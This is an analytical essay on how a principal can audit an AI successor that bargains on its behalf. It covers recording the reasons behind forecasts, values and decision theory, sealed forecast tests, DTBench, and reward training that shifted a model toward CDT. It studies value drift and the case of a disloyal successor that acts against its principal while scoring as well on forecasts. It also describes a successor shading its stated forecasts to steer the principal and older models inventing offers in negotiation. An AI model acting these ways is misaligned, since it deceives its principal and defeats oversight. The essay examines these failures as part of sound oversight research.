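Each entry needs a reason as well as a value. Suppose the predecessor scores a failed bargain as zero and notes that it expects no retaliation, and the successor scores it lower. If the successor has found that retaliation is likely, it has corrected a forecast. If it simply dislikes conflict more, it has changed a weight. The scores alone would not distinguish the two. If the successor later designs its own successor, it has to pass on the reasons along with the authority.

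Restating an aim can be legitimate. Demski and Garrabrant describe *ontological crises*, in which the things an agent values turn out not to exist in a better model of the world. For example, a successor told to maximise "the principal's share" might discover that the principal is a group whose members value the units differently. A record of what the share was for would help a reviewer judge whether the restated aim is faithful to the original.

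The layers are not perfectly separate. A comment on Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) points out that preferences depend on both probabilities and utilities, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) makes the two even harder to separate. The record therefore can't prove which layer a change belongs to, but it forces the successor to commit to an explanation that others can test.

### The record for the 60-or-45 example

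A demand for 60 succeeds if the counterpart names 40 or less, and a demand for 45 succeeds if it names 55 or less. The predecessor's forecast success rates of 0.8 and 0.95 therefore imply a 0.8 chance that the counterpart names at most 40, a 0.15 chance that it names more than 40 but no more than 55, and a 0.05 chance that it names more than 55. The record should include these three probabilities, the evidence for them, and the predecessor's method for reaching them. It would also list causal decision theory as the predecessor's decision theory and the principal's share as its aim, with no weight on the counterpart's gain and no extra loss for a breakdown.

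The record should also include the turning point for each possible explanation. For example, 60 stops being the better demand when its chance of success falls below 0.7125. A successor that names 45 then has to report changes large enough to explain its choice. If it reports only that the chance has fallen to 0.75, that doesn't explain the choice, because 60 is still the better demand.

Suppose the successor thinks of a kind of counterpart that the predecessor never considered, one committed to an equal split that always names 50. Let *r* be the starting probability of meeting one. If the successor scales down its other forecasts in proportion, demanding 45 is better than demanding 60 once *r* exceeds about 0.104. The threshold is the same for an evidential reasoner that suspects the counterpart of mirroring it, because in both cases, if the added possibility is true, a demand for 60 always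 fails and a demand for 45 always succeeds. But the discovery of a new kind of counterpart belongs under facts and forecasts, while the mirroring argument depends on a change of decision theory.

The method of scaling the old forecasts in proportion also belongs in the record. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) notes that critics of this popular rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, argue that discovering a new possibility may also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For instance, learning that some counterparts insist on equal splits might make it more likely that others will demand more than 40.

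### Starting attitudes that no test can check

Unlike forecasts, some entries can never be checked against evidence. In 2025 DiGiovanni argued that these need particular care, and called their subjects *wisdom concepts*. A wisdom concept affects what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but there is no clear objective way to verify that one view of it is more correct than another. Examples include which beliefs are rational before any evidence comes in, how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, and which decision theory to follow. When a demand for 60 ends in breakdown, the outcome can't settle whether the demand was a mistake, because that depends on what the agent should have believed and how it should have chosen.

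An AI could therefore do very well on everything that has an objective test, and have no wish to disempower anyone, yet hold views on these concepts that its principal would reject on reflection. The first systems trusted with such questions will shape the views of later ones, so early errors could persist. DiGiovanni concludes that people can't leave all of this thinking to AI, though how much of it they need to do in advance remains open.

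DiGiovanni imagines a dialogue between two copies of a capable, aligned AI that are considering whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One copy estimates a 0.213 chance that certain of these superintelligences make decisions the way it does. It defends its methods by pointing to their past success, and the other asks why past success is a reason to use them here. Eventually they turn to records of what their developers thought in 2030, planning to idealise those views, and get stuck on what "idealise" means. A successor with only a record of its principal's opinions would have the same problem. The record also needs to include how the principal wants those opinions improved, for instance which kinds of argument the principal would regard as manipulation.

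A more hopeful view is that a good system will correct a poor starting point. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines an AI that knows its makers' starting probabilities are one of two sets, but not which. The wrong set is so bad that acting on even an equal mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the makers' standards. The makers would clearly want the AI to find out which set is right and use it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are also still working out which starting beliefs they endorse.

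This makes it less important to get every entry right, but the AI in the example already accepts that its makers' endorsement matters and has some sound way to recognise it. A successor that didn't accept this, or couldn't recognise their endorsement, might make the record worse while trying to correct it. There is most reason to hope that a successor will fix mistaken forecasts, and least reason to hope that it will fix mistaken ideas about what counts as a correction.

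### Commitments and unforeseen counterparts

A predecessor may also leave commitments behind, and it has to record when the successor may revise them. Macé and colleagues study this with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first, after perfectly predicting how Alice will respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. She commits to daring even if she sees the predictor dare, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. She hasn't considered that a "crazy" predictor might dare whatever she plans, and she then sees the predictor dare.

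A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan, so Alice crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what probability *c* it would have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability. Always daring is worth −10*c*, because Alice loses 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a normal one. Planning to swerve if the predictor dares is worth −1, because a normal predictor will foresee it and dare. Swerving is therefore the better plan when *c* is above 0.1. Alice swerves if she settles on 0.5, but if she settles on 0.05 she still dares, even though she has already seen the predictor dare and will crash. An agent that simply responded to what it saw would swerve in both cases.

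An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal predictor can dare in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, after which she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this because her plan is still best by the starting probabilities she now endorses. They also consider an agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would make it exploitable, but think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. Kokotajlo objected that the commitment race would continue, with agents racing to make threats that change what others are aware of. One reply is that the agent yields only where it would have chosen to yield had it been fully aware from the start. Yielding may be right in those cases, but it still rewards the counterpart for making the threat. The record could therefore include a requirement to review a discovery more closely when the counterpart prompted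 it.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, doubts that open-mindedness removes the trade-off. Learning helps an agent act well, but if its choices depend on what it learns, others can manipulate those choices. It can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned. Soto thinks most superintelligences are unlikely to converge on the same degree of updatelessness, so a principal shouldn't assume that the successor will be as updateless as its predecessor. Critics reply that information can't harm an updateless agent, since it responds as its earlier self would have wanted.

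That reply is only as good as the earlier self's beliefs. In Demski's essay, a powerful being flips a coin once and then asks you for $100 every week. If the coin had landed the other way, the being would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid. An updateless agent with fixed starting probabilities pays forever to benefit a world that never existed. Demski suggests a compromise based on bargaining between the two possible worlds. If you have $500 and face five such requests, paying twice maximises the product of your final wealth in the two worlds ($20,500 × $300). A record could similarly cap what the successor may sacrifice to honour an old commitment.

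*Geometric UDT* develops the bargaining idea into a concrete proposal, which Demski doesn't consider perfect. For example, if two hypotheses conflict completely, the method becomes indifferent between improving on the fallback policy and staying with it. According to his MATS mentor profile, Demski has since given decision theory lower priority and is now modelling when human scientific and philosophical progress should trust AI progress.

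### Two wordings to avoid

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and Alice, who fears conflict, commits to accept any offer above 20. DiGiovanni uses this rule as an example of fixing too much too early. If Bob knows the rule, he can offer 21 and keep 79. Alice hadn't thought of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's policy of accepting an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If she accepts 21 with probability 0.6, Bob can expect only 47.4 from offering it, so he does better by offering an even split. Her original rule forbids her from switching to this better policy, even though the policy serves the same aims. The record should have stated the rule's purpose, which was to avoid needless conflict without giving away too much.

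A more flexible rule can fail in ways that are harder to notice. An AI might commit to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset. To apply the rule, it has to define "maximally wise", and it might base that definition on its current hypotheses, concepts and principles for setting starting probabilities. If it later stops believing that rational agents should reason with such probabilities at all, the commitment still binds it to the old method. DiGiovanni suggests letting the agent adopt any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, but nobody has a good specification of which refinements those are. Until someone does, whoever writes the record can at least label its definition of wisdom as provisional and state who may revise it.

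### Too rigid or too loose

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if it expected that staying open would give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. For a predecessor, this is the risk that its successor's values will drift. To allow for moral improvement and still detect drift, the record has to permit some changes of weights but not others.

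This example uses the earlier figures, in which handing over gains 200 squared units if the successor's values have held and loses 1,400 if they have drifted. The pass rates are invented. If the successor fails, the predecessor decides instead, so there is no gain or loss.

| Record | Undrifted successors that pass | Drifted successors that pass | Average gain if 20% drift | Average gain if 2% drift |
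|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 30% | 2% | 42 | 58 |
| Moderate | 75% | 10% | 92 | 144 |
| Loose | 95% | 70% | −44 | 167 |

The loose record does best when drift is rare and worst when it is common. A principal who doesn't know how common drift is can vary the strictness by layer, letting forecasts follow the evidence but requiring strong reasons for any change in the weights.

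## Testing its forecasts and its models of counterparts

The principal can check the forecasts against evidence more directly than anything else in the record. If the predecessor forecasts a 0.8 chance that a demand for 60 will succeed and the successor forecasts 0.65, the principal can make the same demand of other counterparts and count how many accept. Counting acceptances can't settle the weights or the decision theory, so the principal should test the forecasts first. The results will also help it estimate *G*, its gain from handing over if the successor's values have held.

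### Sealed forecasts

The tester gathers counterparts that neither system has met and draws up a list of offers. Both systems get the same information about each counterpart and state the probability that it will accept each offer. The tester stores these forecasts where neither the systems nor the counterparts can read or change them, makes the offers, and scores the forecasts against the responses.

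The systems should not make the offers themselves, because a system that both forecast and negotiated could make its forecasts come true, for instance by presenting an offer clumsily after predicting that it would fail. The tester should also choose at random which counterparts get which offers. If only weak-looking counterparts faced high demands, their acceptance rate would be poor evidence of how others would respond. When the counterparts are programs, the tester can make each offer to a fresh copy of the same counterpart and see every response. In the 60-or-45 example, one response is enough, because the counterpart's number determines whether 60 and 45 would each have succeeded. The tester should not use copies of the successor as counterparts, because the successor's own choice would be evidence of theirs. That case belongs in the tests of its decision theory.

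### Calibration and telling cases apart

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

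The forecaster can affect only the second part, so it does best by stating the probability it believes. If a successor believed 0.8 but said 0.65 because it wanted the principal to demand less, it would expect to worsen its score by 0.0225.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose 100 unfamiliar counterparts would all accept a demand for 45, and 50 of them would also accept a demand for 60. A *flat* forecaster gives every counterpart a 0.5 chance of accepting 60. A *sharp* forecaster gives 50 of them a 0.9 chance and the other 50 a 0.1 chance. These forecasts are calibrated, since 45 of the first group and 5 of the second would accept. A *timid* forecaster sorts the counterparts into the same two groups but gives them chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The principal demands 60 when the forecast is above 0.75,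 because 60 times the chance of acceptance is then more than the certain 45.

| Forecaster | Calibrated | AUC | Brier score | Principal's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.5 for everyone) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 45.0 |
| Sharp (0.9 or 0.1) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.09 | 49.5 |
| Timid (0.6 or 0.4) | No | 0.90 | 0.18 | 45.0 |

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a forecaster separates counterparts that accept from those that refuse. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepter had a higher forecast of acceptance than a randomly chosen refuser, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

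The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for bargaining, because its forecasts never give the principal a reason to treat counterparts differently, and no correction can change that. Without correction, the timid forecaster earns nothing extra either, but the test shows that its forecasts of 0.6 should be read as 0.9. A principal that makes this correction gets the full 49.5.

The last column may matter most to the principal. The tester should calculate it by applying the principal's values to each system's forecasts, rather than letting the systems pick the demands, so that value drift can't affect the result. Brier scores alone can mislead because they don't measure whether a forecast error changes the decision. If a counterpart's true chance of accepting 60 is 0.95 and the forecast is 0.8, the error adds 0.0225 to the expected score but leaves the demand unchanged. If the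 true chance is 0.7, the same forecast adds only 0.01, but it leads the principal to demand 60, which is worth 42 on average, when 45 was available.

The test needs many bargains. Suppose the predecessor says the chance is 0.8, the successor says 0.65, and the successor is right. The expected difference between their average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 160 independent bargains. If the successor correctly said 0.75 instead, it would take about 1,200.

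### How well AI forecasts now

AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of professionals competes with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points.

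Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the score for yes-or-no questions is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots'. A 20-point lead therefore means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found near-equality between AI models and people selected for outstanding forecasting records.

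A principal could hope for a similar improvement between its predecessor and a successor built a year later. But a bargaining forecast is conditional, since it gives the chance that a counterpart will accept *if* the principal demands 60. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

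The principal also needs to know what difference the demand itself makes. The institute studies forecasts of cause and effect with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. Putting different offers to fresh copies of a counterpart is a similar method.

Forecasts about AI have a poor record. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous math problems) that year. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may also misjudge what a new AI counterpart can do.

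### Predicting an unfamiliar agent

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes an experiment close to the sealed test. The experiment measured how well a program could predict an unfamiliar AI agent's next move after seeing between 0 and 16 of its earlier games. In one type of game, two agents divided a sum over several rounds. In the other, they haggled over the price of an item. The researchers trained the program on games between 13 leading language models, then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition in December 2025.

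The best method gave a small language model the game so far and used its *hidden state*, the numbers it computes internally before answering, instead of its answer. A statistical model combined these numbers with the history of offers. In the division game, the AUC for predicting whether an agent would accept rose from about 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with 16.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, scored about 0.77 with 16 games when asked for the answer directly. It did far worse at predicting the size of an agent's next offer. In the division game, it typically did worse than guessing the average offer every time. Newer models may do better, but a principal should try more than one way of getting a forecast before concluding that a successor has poor information.

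The number of earlier games also matters. A successor that predicts well after 16 games may do only modestly better than chance at a first meeting, and a final bargain could be with a counterpart it has never met. The tester should therefore score forecasts separately by how much each system knew about the counterpart. A large pool of agents can also be less varied than it looks. All 91 agents used the same family of Gemini models, and each team's successive versions counted as separate agents.

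### Good models and poor bargains

A system can model its counterpart accurately and still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three mid-sized language models in games with hidden information. They fitted simple statistical readouts to the models' hidden states to estimate things like an opponent's strategy or private card. In four of five tasks, these readouts were more accurate than the models' stated answers.

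In repeated games with two possible actions, the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time. This was partly because the models favoured actions with particular letter labels. The models also got worse at revising their internal estimates as play continued. By the tenth round, the correlation between their revisions and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial level.

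These findings add another possible explanation for the successor's demand of 45. It might estimate that a demand of 60 has a 0.8 chance of success, care only about the principal's share, and still demand 45 because it fails to act on what it knows. Testing its forecasts would not reveal this failure, and an observer might mistake it for a change of values. Repeating the choice with the options relabelled or reordered would help to detect the failure.

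Better information about a counterpart can even make a model's behaviour resemble generosity. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. They scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal). When they told only the seller what the buyer cared about, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the information clearly didn't give the seller an advantage. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

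In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought buyers wanted but often got nothing in return, and the final price depended much more on the opening price than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted back didn't make the agreements more efficient. Someone who saw only the deals might conclude that informed sellers had started to care about buyers, although the researchers had changed only what the sellers knew.

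The ultimatum game raises the same difficulty with AI as with people. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six mostly small language models with sums from $10 to $10,000. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the sum and Llama 3.2 offered 67.9%. The larger Llama 3.3 offered nearly everything when playing for itself against another AI, but only about a fifth when advising a person facing an AI. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that all six models gave up a substantial part of what a proposer could have earned.

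Araujo and Uhlig attribute the most generous offers to an "altruistic mode" that may come from training models to be helpful. Yet the models often justified these offers as the safest way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised keeping $1 of $10 to maximise the chance of getting anything. This reasoning could reflect a very pessimistic forecast or a strong dislike of failure, or it could be unrelated to what produced the offer. Araujo and Uhlig warn against treating the stated reasons as proof of how a model chose. To help separate these possibilities, they could have asked each proposer how likely the responder was to accept every possible split, as Bellemare and colleagues did with people.

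More capable models tend to bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations, more capable agents achieved more of the available gain and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about judging the successor by whether the principal likes the resulting deals, instead of running these tests. In December 2025, the company set up a market in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting them.

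Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone in two of them. Each participant in the other two had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were sizeable, since the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. However, the price estimates use only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

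The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split is compatible with no preference, but also with a true share of anywhere from about 40% to 80% preferring Opus, so some people may have noticed. A survey of this size could not reliably identify the better bargainer, even though Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets.

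A client usually can't compare the deal it got with the deal it could have had, and it may even be more satisfied with the worse bargainer. For example, a client that dislikes failed negotiations might be happier with a successor that always names 45, even though by the predecessor's figures this loses 5.25 units on average.

Prices are a better measure than satisfaction, but an agent can get a better price and still bargain unwisely. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a doubtful purchase at any price. Another asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle because the other traders were his colleagues, so an agent that ignored him to gain a few dollars would have served him badly.

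How an agent gets a price also matters. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some older models invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. A principal might reject that tactic even when it works, and in a final agreement, a discovered lie could lose far more than it gained.

A price advantage also depends on the counterpart. Opus's gains as a seller came at the buyer's expense, and a counterpart with an equally capable agent could cancel the advantage. The tester should therefore include counterparts as capable as the successor. The tester should also check that each deal was worth making and that the successor used acceptable means.

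### Where the test cases stop being a guide

High-stakes bargains between advanced agents are rare, so most test cases will be smaller and simpler than the one that matters. Behaviour can change greatly with the stakes, even within a single game. In Araujo and Uhlig's fitted estimates, a DeepSeek model playing for itself against another AI offered 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000. When the other player was a person, the model offered half at every stake. A forecaster that had learned from the $10 games, or from the games with people, would have been badly wrong about the $10,000 game between AIs. The money was also hypothetical, and real stakes could change behaviour again.

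The tester can at least measure how quickly accuracy declines in unfamiliar cases by keeping some kinds of counterpart and the highest stakes out of the systems' practice cases, then scoring forecasts for them separately. If a successor scores 0.10 on familiar kinds of counterpart and 0.20 on new ones, where lower is better, the principal should plan around 0.20 for an unfamiliar counterpart, or a worse score if the final bargain is even less familiar than the test cases.

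Counterparts may also change their behaviour because the successor is modelling them. Suppose a counterpart would settle for 40 of 100 units, so the successor could successfully demand 60. If the counterpart knows that the successor always demands as much as it expects to get, it has a reason to insist on 55 whenever the successor might be watching. If it keeps this up in the final bargain, the successor will forecast that a demand for 60 would fail, and will demand 45 instead. The forecast is correct, but the principal gets 15 units less than if the counterpart had never adapted.

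A counterpart could also exploit the successor's predictable errors. In the repeated games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the first and most recent moves were most accessible in a model's hidden state. They suggest that an opponent could cooperate at the start, take advantage of the model in the middle, and cooperate again near the end. Shapira and colleagues' predictor worked from finished games, so the agents in their test could not react to it. A more demanding test would give some counterparts the successor's earlier forecasts and choices, reward them for gaining more from the successor, and compare their results with those of counterparts that knew nothing about it.

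A principal cannot tell from a successor's forecasts, however good, what it will use them for. In the example with 100 counterparts, suppose a successor has the sharp forecaster's information and demands 60 from half of them and 45 from the rest. If it is loyal and demands 60 from those likely to accept, the principal gets 49.5 on average. If it wants the principal to do badly and demands 60 from those likely to refuse, the principal gets 25.5. Choosing at random would have given 37.5, so the information lets a loyal successor raise the principal's average by 12 and a disloyal one lower it by 12. Both successors would get the same Brier score, and a principal could tell them apart only by how they act on the same forecasts.

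## Testing its decision theory

The tester should measure the successor's *skill*, its ability to work out what each decision theory recommends, separately from its *attitude*, the theory it would follow itself. Skill questions have right answers, but experts disagree about which attitude is correct. A successor can improve in skill without changing its attitude, and vice versa.

In the 60-or-45 example, the record lists causal decision theory (CDT) as the predecessor's theory. A successor that miscalculates what CDT recommends has made a mistake. One that calculates correctly and then follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has changed its attitude, and the record requires it to give reasons.

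### Predictors and copies

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, EDT values taking one box at 1,000,000*a* dollars on average and taking both at 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*), so it recommends taking one box whenever *a* is above 0.5005.

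The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem too. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2. In effect, each player decides whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2.

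If the other player is a copy of you, CDT recommends defecting, because that gets you one more point whatever the copy does. EDT's recommendation depends on *r*, the probability that the copy cooperates if you cooperate minus the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating loses you 1 point but leads you to expect 2*r* more from the copy, so EDT recommends it when *r* is above 0.5. If the copy always mirrors you, *r* is 1. But if you had measured exactly how often you cooperate in such games, you would learn nothing new about your copy from your own choice, so *r* would be 0 and EDT would recommend defecting. Two followers of EDT can therefore choose differently because one knows more about itself.

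A bargainer's decision theory affects both what it demands and what it accepts. In the 60-or-45 example, a follower of EDT can lower its demand from 60 to 45 because it suspects that its counterpart reasons the same way, but that suspicion would not move a follower of CDT. Now suppose the counterpart can predict the successor's responses and makes a single offer out of 100 units. A successor that follows CDT will accept 1 unit, since the alternative is nothing, so the counterpart offers 1. A successor that follows ordinary EDT would also accept that offer once it was on the table. An updateless successor might instead follow a policy of refusing anything below 40, and a counterpart that foresaw this would offer 40. If some counterparts offer 20 whatever the successor plans to do, the policy loses those 20 units each time, but it still does better on average than accepting any offer as long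 as fewer than about 66% of counterparts are like that.

### What DTBench measures

The most developed test of skill and attitude is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about predictors, copies and similar agents. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked the answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test skill and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitude, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

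*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the skill questions correctly and missed about eight. On decision theory, the skill score can still identify a weak system, but it hardly separates the newest ones. If a predecessor scores 97% and its successor 98%, the successor answered only about four more questions correctly. The index also measures how well models judge arguments and how consistent their views are, and the best models are still well below the maximum score on both.

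The attitude score needs care too, because some of its questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the user. The benchmark counts "no" as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might still see no duty to warn.

DTBench also gives little evidence of whether a system is updateless. *Functional decision theory* (FDT), a relative of the updateless theories, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for example in a predictor's model of you. It recommends the output that would have the best results wherever the procedure runs. FDT agrees with EDT on nearly all the attitude questions, so a high EDT score could come from a follower of either. The difference could decide whether a bargainer accepts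 1 unit or holds out for 40, and a tester would have to write extra questions to detect it.

### Why skilled models lean towards EDT

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that language models that were better at decision theory also tended to favour EDT more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with fewer safeguards) reproduced the pattern with newer models. Both skill and agreement with EDT also rose when models had more computing power to think before answering.

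In a later comparison, skill and rejection of causal decision theory (CDT) had a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all developers. For Anthropic's flagship models, the correlation between attitude toward CDT and release date was also 0.97. The correlation with skill might therefore be due to something else that changed from one generation to the next.

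Other surveys in 2026 suggest many models lean towards FDT in particular. In an informal trial early in the year, seven leading chatbots all took one box in Newcomb's problem. When researchers later asked for the correct decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts. Anthropic also examined 102 attitude answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those.

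FDT does not explain every departure from EDT, though. After setting aside questions that also measure other things, one analysis found 17 on which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 did not consistently give EDT's answer. FDT and EDT give the same answer on 13 of those, so following FDT consistently would not have led to a different answer from EDT's.

The trend towards EDT and FDT could mean that better reasoners converge on better theories. The results on thinking time support this, because thinking longer doesn't change a model's training data. The 2024 research also tested whether all models share a fixed bias towards EDT, which the skilled ones apply more accurately. A model's overall skill still predicted its attitude after controlling for its skill on the particular scenario, which is evidence against that explanation.

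Alternatively, the models may have picked up the same opinions from the same texts. In a 2013 survey of users of LessWrong, an internet forum where decision theory is a long-standing topic, taking one box was about nine times as popular as taking both. Professional philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, the largest group of them, about 39%, would take both. Models trained largely on forum discussions of the subject would tend to give the forum's answer, and their agreement with each other would add little evidence that the answer is correct.

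Anthropic gives an example of a model drawing on a text it knew. Mythos 5 had to say whether an agent should pay a blackmailer. It reasoned through EDT, CDT and FDT, then identified the puzzle as one from the paper that introduced FDT and noted the expected answer. Longer thinking gives a model more time both to recognise a source and to reason better, so the thinking-time result is consistent with both explanations. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but only one when instructed to ignore what philosophers think. That suggests some deference to experts, although here it favoured CDT.

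Both explanations are probably partly right. Testing models on new problems with no published answer would help to separate them, as would testing models trained without discussions of decision theory. Until someone runs such tests, a principal shouldn't conclude from a successor's move towards EDT or FDT that it is wiser, even if every other new model has made the same move.

### How rewards moved one model towards CDT

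The way developers reward a model can also shift its attitude. In August 2026, researchers demonstrated this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. They wrote 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player was another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. One version had two stallholders at a one-day fair choosing whether to hold or cut their prices. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

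The researchers trained Kimi with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Kimi produced a group of 16 answers, and the researchers graded each one by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

With the payoffs given earlier, this method always favours defection. Suppose *k* of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer gains 1 point against each of the other *k* − 1 cooperating answers and loses 1 against each of the 16 − *k* that defect, for a total of 2*k* − 17. Each defecting answer gains 2 points against each of the *k* that cooperate and nothing against the rest, for a total of 2*k*. The defecting answer is always 17 points ahead, or about 1.13 points per opponent. For a group of *n* answers, the lead per opponent is (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1), which is always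 more than 1 point.

| Answers that cooperate, out of 16 | Average score if cooperating | Average score if defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Groups do best when every answer cooperates, but the training compares answers only within a group. When all 16 cooperate, none scores above the average, so training doesn't reinforce cooperation. If one answer defects, it scores 2.00 while the others score 0.87, and the model becomes more likely to defect and to reason in ways that lead to defection. Some prompts gave 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, which strengthened this effect.

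After 70 steps of training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing with CDT. The change spread beyond the kind of game used in training. Of the 24 questions where Kimi moved from EDT to CDT, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract.

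It isn't clear whether Kimi's skill also changed, because the researchers gave no score from before training. After training, Kimi answered just under 90% of the skill questions correctly, compared with the 40% expected from guessing, so it could still work out what the theories recommend.

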